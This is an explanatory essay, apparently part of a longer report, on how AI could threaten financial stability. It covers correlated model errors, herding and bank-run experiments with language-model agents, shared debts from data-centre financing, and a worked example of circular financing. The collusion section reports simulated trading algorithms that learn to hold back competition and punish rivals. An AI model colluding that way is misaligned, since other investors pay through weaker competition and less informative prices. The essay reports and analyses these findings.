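In 2017 the FSB warned that firms might react "as if" they were "a single node", which is an extreme case. Two banks with similar models will usually share some mistakes and differ on others. This overlap is measured by the correlation between their errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the banks always err by the same amount in the same direction.

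Suppose N firms each estimate the share of borrowers who will default. Each firm's error has variance s², a measure of how far off it tends to be, and any two firms' errors have correlation r. The variance of the firms' average error is then:

s² × [r + (1 − r) / N]

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the N errors, which has N terms of s², one for each firm, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of firms. Dividing that variance by N² gives the variance of the average error. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero because mistakes peculiar to one firm cancel out, but r stays the same.

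The table applies the formula to 50 firms, each of which is typically wrong by 2 percentage points.

| Correlation between firms' errors | Variance of the average error | Typical average error | Number of independent firms that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02s² | 0.28 points | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.22s² | 0.93 points | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.41s² | 1.28 points | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.61s² | 1.56 points | 1.6 |
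| 1 | s² | 2 points | 1 |

If the errors of 50 firms have a correlation of 0.6, their typical joint error is about 5.5 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Raising the number of firms to 500 would barely reduce the joint error. The firms also disagree less, which matters in a market because a seller needs a buyer who thinks the price is too low.

But human errors are correlated too, so 5.5 is the wrong number for judging AI. Bankers read the same news and use the same credit ratings. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, a switch to AI models whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 would raise the typical joint error by only about 21%. If AI also made each firm's own errors 18% smaller, the joint error would not rise. So the case against shared models depends on how their errors compare with those of the people they replace, in both correlation and size.

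### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to another set of 14,042. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on the right answers. Pairs among the 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Pairs among the 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

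The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't stand in for r in the formula. Kim and colleagues got a closer match in another test, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of models from different companies. This figure may overstate the problem, because if the human was too harsh on a résumé, every model that rated it fairly would seem to err in the same direction.

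More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Banks that each choose the best model may therefore become more alike without meaning to. A list of their suppliers would not always show this similarity. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

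Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error may not explain the whole gap. But the same thing could happen in lending. If one bank's model wrongly rejects a sound company, the other banks' models might reject it too.

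Some shared errors resemble human biases. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tested eight GPT models, the most recent being GPT-5.4, and found that irrelevant cues changed their investment advice even though their estimates of the odds stayed nearly correct. The AI traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tended to sell an asset once it had risen above the price they paid, although its true value was constant and public. Many copies of such a trader might all sell on the same day, which would affect a market far more than one trader acting alone.

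### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Traders who share a bias may all make the same mistake without looking at each other. Traders who herd instead set aside their own information and copy other people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), tested whether language models herd by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals.

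In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier trades. Over eight periods, traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader is herding if they receive good news about the asset but sell because everyone else is selling.

Hansen and Lee gave these instructions to four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models acted on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In an information cascade, a trader does the same thing whatever its signal. The models did this in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the crowd.

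The models were independent partly because they were naive, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. In one case, the price had fallen from 50 to 15.52 after several sales when an agent received bad news. It reasoned that the bad news left a 30% chance of the asset being worth 100, so the asset was a bargain with a value of 30. It ignored what the sales implied about other traders' news. If it had treated the price as a fair summary of the earlier trades and then factored in its own bad news, it would have valued the asset at about 7.

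A bank would try to train this mistake out of its trading agents. After Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment. The bank's interest may therefore conflict with the market's, since an agent that makes more money for its owner may also be more likely to herd.

Another variation shows that AI agents can go wrong together without copying each other. When Hansen and Lee changed the signals from white and blue to red for good news and green for bad news, the models made very few rational decisions, probably because their training data associate red with losses.

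Haoyang Liu discussed the experiment at a Federal Reserve conference in slides also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. He called the analysis thorough but doubted that it mapped well onto real markets. Nearly all the information an AI model has is public, so it is unclear what its "private signal" would be. The human results date from before 2009, and in practice people and AI will often decide together. Liu also suggested that the models might herd less simply because finance professionals had helped train them not to.

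Other researchers found much more conformity. They gave each AI agent one of two meaningless opinions, showed it all the others' opinions, and asked it to choose again, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. They did not tell the agents to agree. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reports that even groups of 1,000 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reach a consensus. Hansen and Lee used the same model and found almost no herding.

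The two results are compatible, because the agents in the conformity experiment had no evidence except the majority view. A trading agent may ignore the crowd when its own evidence is strong but follow the crowd when that evidence is weak, as it often is in a crisis. But according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

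Theory also gives a reason to expect some restraint. In the model in *AI Information Cascades*, shared AI speeds up herding but also makes a run of identical decisions less persuasive. If ten analysts recommend a share and a trader knows that they all consulted similar AI models, the trader should treat their recommendations as closer to one opinion than ten. This limits herding only if traders know how much the analysts have in common, and the suppliers of AI models often don't disclose their training data.

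### What happened in simulated runs

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, trades could reveal the asset's value but not change it, whereas in a run each withdrawal can leave less for everyone who stays. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Suppose a share is worth 1 today and will be worth 1.2 later if everyone stays. Because the fund loses money when it sells assets early, an investor who stays while the other 29 leave ends up with only about 0.79 under the researchers' settings. An investor therefore gains by staying only if enough others stay too.

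Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. Some used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by repeated trial to favour the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Others used R1, a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Nearly all the Q-learners made the same choice, leaving the fund when the economy was weaker than a certain point and staying when it was stronger. Once the researchers added a risk that the fund would default, the Q-learners left far too often, because after a few bad losses they rarely tried staying again.

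The language-model investors disagreed about what the others would do, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions. Some expected the rest to stay, some assumed an even split, and some prepared for the worst. This counts against the simple claim that everyone who uses the same model will do the same thing. But when each investor received its own imprecise estimate of the state of the economy, which is closer to real life, they formed similar beliefs about what the others would do.

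Newer models did badly in a similar test. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had 15 AI depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. They tested seven models from six families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and used the same model for every depositor in a simulation. The bank failed 77% of the time. In a second test, eight AI lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, which defaulted 83% of the time.

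Four of the seven models let the bank fail in all five attempts. DeepSeek's model saved it in all five but let the borrower default in all five attempts at the lending test, so a supervisor could not safely conclude from one test that a model would prevent failure in another. The bank's failure rate fell sharply, to 26%, when the agents could form a coalition and commit to leaving their money in. Early commitments helped most because they gave the remaining depositors a reason to stay.

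The 77% is not a forecast, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose finances that left the bank's survival uncertain. They also had no human depositors for comparison. Their method may have encouraged runs, since each agent stated a probability of withdrawing and the computer then used that probability to draw its action at random. A person who was 95% inclined to stay would probably stay, but if all 15 agents gave a 5% probability of withdrawing, at least one would withdraw in about 54% of rounds.

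### Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

Correlated behaviour can also be profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few traders know an asset's true value. When one of them buys aggressively, it pushes the price up and reduces profits for all of them. They would make more as a group if they all held back, but each has an incentive to trade a little more than the others.

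Dou and colleagues gave the traders Q-learning programs with identical settings and no means of communicating. The programs learned to hold back from trading aggressively. Where there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect information, they did so by learning to punish aggression. If the price suggested that someone was trading too aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, and the profits disappeared. In noisier markets, aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs wrongly learned to stop trying them. Dou and colleagues attribute this second kind of collusion to "artificial stupidity".

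Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers say there was none. He has a point about the word, though other investors pay for the lack of competition either way. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a regulator might break up a cartel by making it harder for members to detect cheating, but that would do nothing about traders who are merely bad at learning.

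To find out which explanation is right, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made two copies of a simulated market while it was running. They forced a trader to cheat in one copy, then compared its rival's behaviour in the two. The Q-learners had moved 86% of the way from full competition to a perfect cartel, but the rival did not react to the cheating, which was profitable. In a less noisy market the rival responded weakly, and cheating was still profitable. These results support the bad-learning explanation and give little support to the idea that trading programs punish each other for cheating.

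Algorithms that set prices for ordinary products are better at punishing rivals than trading algorithms are. Q-learners in Tran and Yu's pricing test answered a rival's price cut with a larger one, which made the original cut unprofitable. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more advanced learning method and found that punishments made undercutting unprofitable in 36% of simulations. These findings may not carry over to finance, because a shop can see a rival's price, while random trading makes it hard to tell who moved a market.

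Tran and Yu also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with instructions but no special training, and it traded at almost exactly the competitive level. This is only one model in one simple market, but it is a reason not to assume that newer systems will behave like Q-learners.

Collusion would make trading more expensive and prices less informative, but that alone would not cause a crisis. The learning flaw behind it is more worrying. After some bad luck, the Q-learners in the mutual fund experiment stopped choosing an action that was good on average, so they pulled out too often. Those of Dou and colleagues traded too little for much the same reason. If many firms' programs learned from the same terrible week, they might all stop buying in turbulent markets, when sellers most need buyers.

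### How far does a laboratory resemble a market?

Real firms have different clients, data and risk limits, and they often require a person to approve large trades, so their behaviour should vary more than that of identical agents in a simulation. But the simulated traders did not face the forced selling that leverage causes, which can make even prudent firms act alike. The simulation could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

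Markets can work well even when individual traders are foolish, because one trader's mistake offsets another's. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this argument assumes the mistakes are independent, and that a market that can cope with random traders may not cope with traders who share a model. How much difference a shared model makes is hard to predict. *Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of simulated markets, concludes that it is hard to know whether AI traders will produce a bubble.

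Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, described the same difficulty at a conference session, published as the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He and two colleagues let algorithms set prices for an asset, then changed the minimum amount by which a price could move. Economic theory's predictions about the effect of this change "did not work at all". This is awkward for regulators, who usually rely on such theory when they change a market's rules.

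### What a circuit breaker can stop

The best-known example of a crash at machine speed happened on 6 May 2010. American shares were already falling that afternoon when the Dow Jones index dropped roughly another 600 points in five minutes. At its lowest it was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. It then regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes.

American regulators traced this Flash Crash to a program that a fund manager was using to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index futures, contracts that follow the value of the whole market. The program set its pace by the trading volume in the previous minute and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster. Prosecutors later argued that a trader in London had contributed by placing orders he never meant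 to fill.

The slide in futures ended after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. The price had fallen because buyers had temporarily disappeared, not because anything bad had happened to the companies, so even a short pause could work by giving buyers time to come back.

A circuit breaker is a rule that imposes such a pause when prices move too far too fast. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. After 2010, regulators introduced separate rules that pause trading in individual shares. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but shares fell further afterwards because investors still wanted to sell after having time to think.

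A circuit breaker therefore works well against a mechanical spiral but poorly against real losses. It can also cause more selling. A trader who expects a halt at 7% has a reason to sell at 6%, and AI agents that all make this calculation could trigger the halt. While one market is closed, a fund that needs cash will sell whatever it can in another. A 15-minute halt also gives officials in several countries very little time to agree on a rescue, though it is ample time for software to recalculate.

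### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise money. The next day its customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. They had lined up about $100 billion more for the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

Many of the customers were technology start-ups with far more in their accounts than the $250,000 that American deposit insurance covers. They also knew each other and took advice from the same investors, some of whom told them to leave. Because they shared advisers, the bank's thousands of customers behaved more like a few, and people now fear that shared AI models will produce the same kind of correlation.

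Even so, the head of a start-up had to hear the news, decide what to do and log in to the bank. An AI agent that managed the company's cash could do all three in seconds, including at night. Speed matters even if customers withdraw no more money in total. Suppose a bank holds 30 in cash and can borrow another 50 from the central bank, but needs four hours to arrange the loan. Its customers will withdraw 60 altogether.

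| | Withdrawals per hour | Cash runs out after | Loan arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | 5 | 6 hours | 4 hours | The bank survives |
| AI agents decide | 15 | 2 hours | 4 hours | The bank fails |

AI agents could also make some runs less likely. A company with $2 million could have its agent spread the money among eight banks, so that deposit insurance covered all of it and the company had no reason to withdraw it in a panic. An agent might also discover sooner than a frightened person that a rumour is false. These benefits depend on what owners ask their agents to do. An agent told to protect the company's cash above all else will probably withdraw it before checking the rumour.

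A circuit breaker for deposits would be much harder to design. A bank promises its depositors that they can have their money whenever they ask, and they need it to pay wages and rent. An exchange that halts trading in a share breaks no such promise, because nobody guaranteed the owner a buyer. If depositors expected a freeze, they would hurry to withdraw before it began, and a freeze at one bank could alarm customers of others. President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week in March 1933, but by then the panic was nationwide.

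Governments instead rely on deposit insurance, which removes depositors' reason to run, and on emergency loans from central banks. Insurance works for the deposits it covers, however fast a run moves. Emergency loans work only if they arrive in time, so banks can arrange collateral (assets the central bank accepts as security) in advance.

Private markets have no general circuit breaker either. Investment funds negotiate private loans one at a time, so there is no exchange to close and often no current price. Many funds limit how much investors can take out each quarter, which slows a run on the fund. But the fund's lenders can still demand repayment, and investors who cannot get out of one fund may sell something else.

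### Danielsson's argument

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, brings these concerns together in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides that accompanies his textbook on financial systems. He argues that banks care mostly about profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and about survival on the remaining day. On that day, each bank must decide whether to "run" by selling assets and calling in loans, or to "stay" and perhaps buy what others are selling.

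If the shock is small, it is best to stay in the market, and an AI system that recognises this will help to calm it. But if a crisis is coming, an investor does better by getting out before anyone else. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura, which were slowest, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. AI systems would make the same choice much faster, and Danielsson expects that a crisis which once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

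He thinks AI may also make such crises more likely. If a bank's AI system calculates that officials will respond too late to save it, running becomes the safer choice. The systems could coordinate without exchanging messages, because each would react to the effect of the others' sales on market prices.

Danielsson adds that a few suppliers dominate the best models, so most institutions will end up with similar ones, which he calls a monoculture. This would make firms more likely to run at the same time. A central bank that used the same model as the banks might also miss the same danger, and take everybody's agreement as evidence that there was none. Like the earlier official reports, he warns that people come to trust AI in calm times, although it has learned little about crises.

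Danielsson points to the crash of October 1987, to which automatic selling programs contributed, and to August 2007, when investment funds with similar strategies all tried to sell at once. Both episodes show that institutions can sell together, but neither involved modern AI, so they do not show that AI makes the problem worse. The laboratory evidence on monoculture is mixed. Copies of R1 disagreed about whether to leave the mutual fund, while four of the seven models in the bank-run experiment withdrew every time.

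If every depositor had used DeepSeek's model, the bank would have been safe, but if every lender had used it, the borrower would have defaulted. This suggests that when everyone uses the same model, the system can be unusually stable in one kind of emergency and unusually fragile in another, and people may not know which to expect until the emergency comes.

The argument about speed is stronger, because it holds even if only some of the agents are fast. But Danielsson's estimate of minutes or hours is a judgement, not a measurement. Banks could slow a crisis by limiting how much an AI system may sell or transfer without approval, though a bank that expects its rivals to have looser limits will not want to wait.

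### What market practitioners think

Foucault and two practitioners discussed the same questions at the Atlanta Fed session in May 2026, though they were not replying to Danielsson directly. Foucault was the least worried about herding. He noted that one online marketplace offers investors more than 4,000 data sets, and that people using the same algorithm with different data may reach different conclusions. This is a good objection to the strongest version of the monoculture argument. But he added that he had not researched the question, and that algorithms could become more alike if they learned from market data that other algorithms had produced.

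Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, was more worried than Danielsson in one respect. In his simulations, the market began to move in step and go through repeated crises once AI traders that watched the whole market and adapted to it made up only about 6% of it. He described the work as purely experimental, and the threshold depends heavily on how the simulated traders respond to each other. If the 6% figure is even roughly right, supervisors need to act before AI dominates trading.

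Kedrosky's real-life example came from betting markets on which words a politician would say. Gamblers bet too much on familiar words, so anyone who always bet against those words made money. About two hours after the Wall Street Journal described the strategy, many AI-written programs were using it and the profit had gone. This shows how quickly AI can make traders act alike. But the programs were also correcting a mistaken price, as a market is supposed to do, and the danger comes when traders all make the same mistake at once.

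Kedrosky also tested how language models responded to seven thinly disguised episodes from financial history, including the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. They overreacted to trivial events and underreacted to serious ones. That seems to conflict with the runs that Fu and colleagues observed, although a model might well predict that a crisis will pass and still withdraw its money when it has some to lose. If Kedrosky is right, AI agents might wait too long to withdraw at first, which would give officials more time, and then withdraw together once the losses were obvious.

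As a remedy, Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at Barclays, called it a "no-brainer" to use models from several vendors for important decisions. He also recommended models that firms can download and inspect. Using several vendors would help with outages, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would do less for shared errors. In their résumé test, the correlation was about 0.65 for models from different companies and 0.67 for different models from the same company. If those figures applied to 50 banks, switching from several models by one developer to models by several developers would reduce the typical joint error by less than 2%.

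The improvement would be larger if all 50 banks had been using one identical model in the same way. Lowering the correlation from 1 to 0.65 would cut the typical joint error by about 19%, a worthwhile gain, though most of the shared error would remain. Foucault's point suggests that banks might gain more by giving their models different data and by keeping some experienced people who reach their own view before seeing the model's recommendation.

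## Could the financing of the AI boom cause a crisis?

The AI boom could also damage the financial system through its debts, because the companies that build data centres might not earn enough to repay their lenders. A bust would probably hurt shareholders most, as the dotcom crash did, and large American banks look able to bear the direct losses on their loans. But the boom depended much more on debt in 2026 than before, and officials cannot yet say how much borrowed money supports the riskiest parts of the boom.

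### Who pays for a data centre?

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, at first paid for AI data centres mainly with profits from their other businesses, which put shareholders' money at risk rather than lenders'. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found that this cash flow had limited hyperscalers' borrowing, at least until 2026.

In January 2026, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that companies would have to turn from cash to debt. It judged the risks to financial stability "moderate", but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets, which suggested that shareholders were more confident than lenders.

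Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) issued by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% three years earlier. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, with about $1.5 trillion of it from outside the companies.

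So far investors have been willing to lend. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that euro-area investors had absorbed hyperscalers' bonds smoothly. Lagarde (2026) found only small, temporary effects on other companies' bonds and no significant effect on governments' borrowing costs. But the hyperscalers now pay more to borrow, and she expects a wider range of AI companies to issue much more debt.

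Separate companies, each set up to own a single project, owe some of the debt. The best-known example is the joint venture that owns Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80% of the venture, and Meta agreed to rent the buildings. The project's bonds were rated A+ but paid 6.58% interest. The first lease lasts only four years, so Meta also promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves and the buildings are worth too little.

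This arrangement keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Under American rules, a company does not record a lease as a liability until the asset comes into use (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). ECB staff call such commitments "debt-like in economic terms". These commitments are legal and companies disclose them in footnotes, but a reader who looks only at reported debt will miss them.

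ECB staff also worry about loans that last longer than the equipment they paid for. Suppose a company borrows 80 towards chips that cost 100, and repays 10 a year. If the chips' resale value falls by 20 a year, then after three years the company still owes 50 but the chips are worth only 40, too little to secure the loan.

| Years after purchase | Resale value of the chips | Loan still owed |
|---|---|---|
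| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 |

If the chips lasted eight years and lost value steadily, they would always be worth more than the loan. The loan's safety therefore depends on how quickly better chips make the old ones obsolete, and nobody has enough experience with AI chips to be sure. The houses that secured loans before 2008 could also fall in price, but few became obsolete within five years.

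### How one payment can be an investment and a sale

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are a clear example of circular financing. By November 2024 Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had made Amazon its main cloud supplier. Amazon's annual report for that year disclosed both the investment and a commercial agreement to provide Anthropic with cloud services.

Suppose Amazon pays 100 for Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud services, which cost Amazon 60 to provide. New investors then value Anthropic at 50% more.

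| Step | Change in Amazon's cash since the start | Value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic | Amazon's total reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys the shares | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's cloud | −60 | 100 | 40 |
| New investors value Anthropic more highly | −60 | 150 | 90 |

Amazon records the first payment as an investment, so it does not reduce profit. When the same 100 comes back, Amazon records it as revenue. Amazon then reports a profit of 90, although it has less cash than it started with and no outside customer has bought anything. The last step has also happened in practice. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic.

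The real case is less circular than the example. Anthropic has many paying customers and other investors, so no one can say which of its dollars went to Amazon. Suppliers also commonly lend to their customers, as carmakers do when they sell cars on credit. This lending becomes dangerous when customers could not keep buying without the supplier's money.

Some AI companies seem to be in that position. Michael Barr, a serving Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech on 16 November that hyperscalers and chip designers held more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that he considers these holdings a small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but the funding essential for the companies that receive it. His colleague Michelle Bowman said on 10 November that AI revenue did not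 yet cover the cost of running today's models and data centres while developing new models, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Some of these companies would have to stop buying from their suppliers if the suppliers no longer invested in them.

Guarantees can concentrate the losses further. On 17 August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments at a campus in Ohio, which SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports, based on Nvidia's filings, that the guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, shrinks over 20 years, and pays out if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. Nvidia also owns a stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could have to pay rent on buildings it does not use just as it lost its investment and a major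 buyer of its chips. The guarantee makes SB Energy's lenders safer by moving their risk to a company that OpenAI's failure would already have hurt.

### What does $3 trillion measure?

Central banks' figures for the boom are easy to confuse, partly because three different quantities are all about $800 billion. One is the annual investment that Gensler cited, and the other two are in the table.

| Measure | Amount | Date | Source |
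|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related borrowing, including private credit | More than $800 billion | Expected for 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI companies | More than $800 billion | Expected by the end of 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | More than $1.1 trillion | October 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies | More than $3 trillion | Mid-2026 | Lichtenberg |
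| Off-balance-sheet commitments of the same seven and Anthropic | More than $4 trillion | Mid-2026 | Lichtenberg |

The Federal Reserve produced the $3 trillion estimate and the ECB the $4 trillion one. They used different methods, so the gap between them is not simply Anthropic's share. The seven companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

Most of these $3 trillion in commitments are future rent and purchase contracts, not hidden loans. Cape Fear Advisors, an investment newsletter, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. About $1.14 trillion was rent on leases that had not started, and $1.93 trillion was contracts to buy goods and services. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, or about 4%. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came too late for the count, would raise that share to about 7%.

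The total counts payments due over decades at face value, although a dollar due in 2046 is a much smaller burden than a dollar due today. It also includes spending that has little to do with AI. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts, for example, cover content as well as chips and energy. A company that contracts to buy electricity also gets the electricity, so it loses the full amount only if that electricity turns out to be useless.

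Still, a company that has agreed to pay rent for 15 years cannot cut its spending quickly if demand disappoints. Developers and suppliers have also borrowed money relying on these promises. The $3 trillion is therefore a useful measure of how hard it would be for the largest companies to cut back, though it is a poor estimate of losses. The non-binding contracts that worry Paulson pose the opposite problem, because companies could back out of them easily.

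### Does the Federal Reserve know who would lose?

Gomes, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in August 2026 that the Federal Reserve did not know enough about who was financing the boom. He thinks it focuses too much on whether AI investment causes inflation and too little on where the debts are. He wants data on private lenders, the links between them, and how losses would spread if AI companies earned less than they expected.

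He also warns against raising interest rates at every sign of pressure from the boom, because this would discourage investment that could raise productivity later. His advice soon became more relevant when some Federal Reserve policymakers raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December, as Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports. Private loans usually have floating rates, so an increase would raise many borrowers' payments within months.

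The Federal Reserve's November report, the first to include a section on data-centre debt, partly answers him. It identifies the holders of the riskier debt as high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies, which are American funds that lend to smaller firms. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities.

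That is a large sum, but much of it is lending to companies such as Microsoft that are unlikely to default. If borrowers defaulted on a fifth of it and the banks recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the banks would lose $100 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks took more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses and still met their minimum capital requirements. An AI bust would bring other losses, since a recession also hurts people with mortgages and credit cards, but AI loans alone would probably not bring down a large bank.

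Barr was also less concerned about direct losses, because debt was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital. Bowman added that most institutions with some exposure were well capitalised and had stable funding. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also finds that euro-area banks would not suffer material direct losses if AI assets fell in price.

All three worry more about connections than about direct losses, though they emphasise different ones. Bowman said that complex deals make it hard to judge whether the other party can pay. The ECB warned that losses could reach banks through their strong links with nonbanks. Barr pointed to hedge funds, whose record leverage could force them to sell assets quickly after a sharp fall in AI shares, even if they had never lent to a data centre.

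Uncertainty about who owns the bad loans can do damage by itself. Investors can avoid an insurer they know has lost heavily, but if they know only that some insurer has, they may avoid them all. Barr said that this kind of opacity makes sell-offs worse, so better data would reduce the danger as well as make it easier to measure.

Some investors are already trying to take their money out of private lending funds. 樊 reports that prices of business development companies have fallen, that funds have kept limiting withdrawals, and that withdrawals exceed new investment. These funds lend to many industries, so the withdrawals don't show what investors think of AI. But the withdrawals could leave private lenders with less money just as AI companies need more.

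### What would a stock market crash cost?

Shareholders have more to lose than lenders. In its November 2026 review, the ECB says AI companies' valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB thinks financing problems or cheaper AI models could leave earnings below those expectations. The ECB also warned of "extreme market concentration" in American technology and AI companies and of an abrupt fall in prices, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

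A year earlier, the ECB had found that big technology companies made up 31.1% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but earned only 20.8% of its profits, as MEXC reported. Investors were therefore paying about 70% more for each dollar of profit at these companies than at the others in the index. Paying that much more would be a serious mistake unless the technology companies' profits grew much faster.

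The Federal Reserve also considered share prices high in both its May and November 2026 reports. But it found that prices had fallen relative to expected profits over the past year, because analysts' profit forecasts had risen faster than prices. This is reassuring only if the forecasts are right. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 financial firms and advisers, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, compared with 50% in the spring.

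Gita Gopinath estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a stock-market fall as large as the dotcom crash would destroy more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth, about 70% of the country's annual output. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion. She thought American consumer spending would grow 3.5 percentage points more slowly, which would take about two percentage points off economic growth even before companies cut investment.

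Her estimate covers the whole stock market, not only AI companies, and it is not a forecast of a crash. The effect on spending is plausible, since it implies that households would spend roughly three or four cents less for each dollar they lost. A drop of two percentage points in growth would cause a recession in most years. But losses on shares that households bought with savings would not by themselves endanger a bank.

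PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026) describes a draft report by career analysts at the US Treasury, which the news site NOTUS obtained and wrote about in July 2026. The analysts thought that AI companies were more closely tied to the rest of the economy than dotcom companies had been, and that a downturn would hurt private credit, cloud providers, chipmakers and utilities as well as shareholders. They did not predict an immediate crash, but expected lower investment, a loss of confidence and slower growth if the industry faltered.

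The analysts also found that individual investors hold a smaller part of the AI boom than they did of the dotcom boom, so a long downturn would fall harder on institutions. The households in Gopinath's warning would still be exposed, because much of what institutions own belongs to households through pensions and funds. The difference matters more for how losses would spread than for who bears them, because a fund may have to sell when its clients want their money back, while an individual who owns shares outright can wait for prices to recover.

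### The case against alarm

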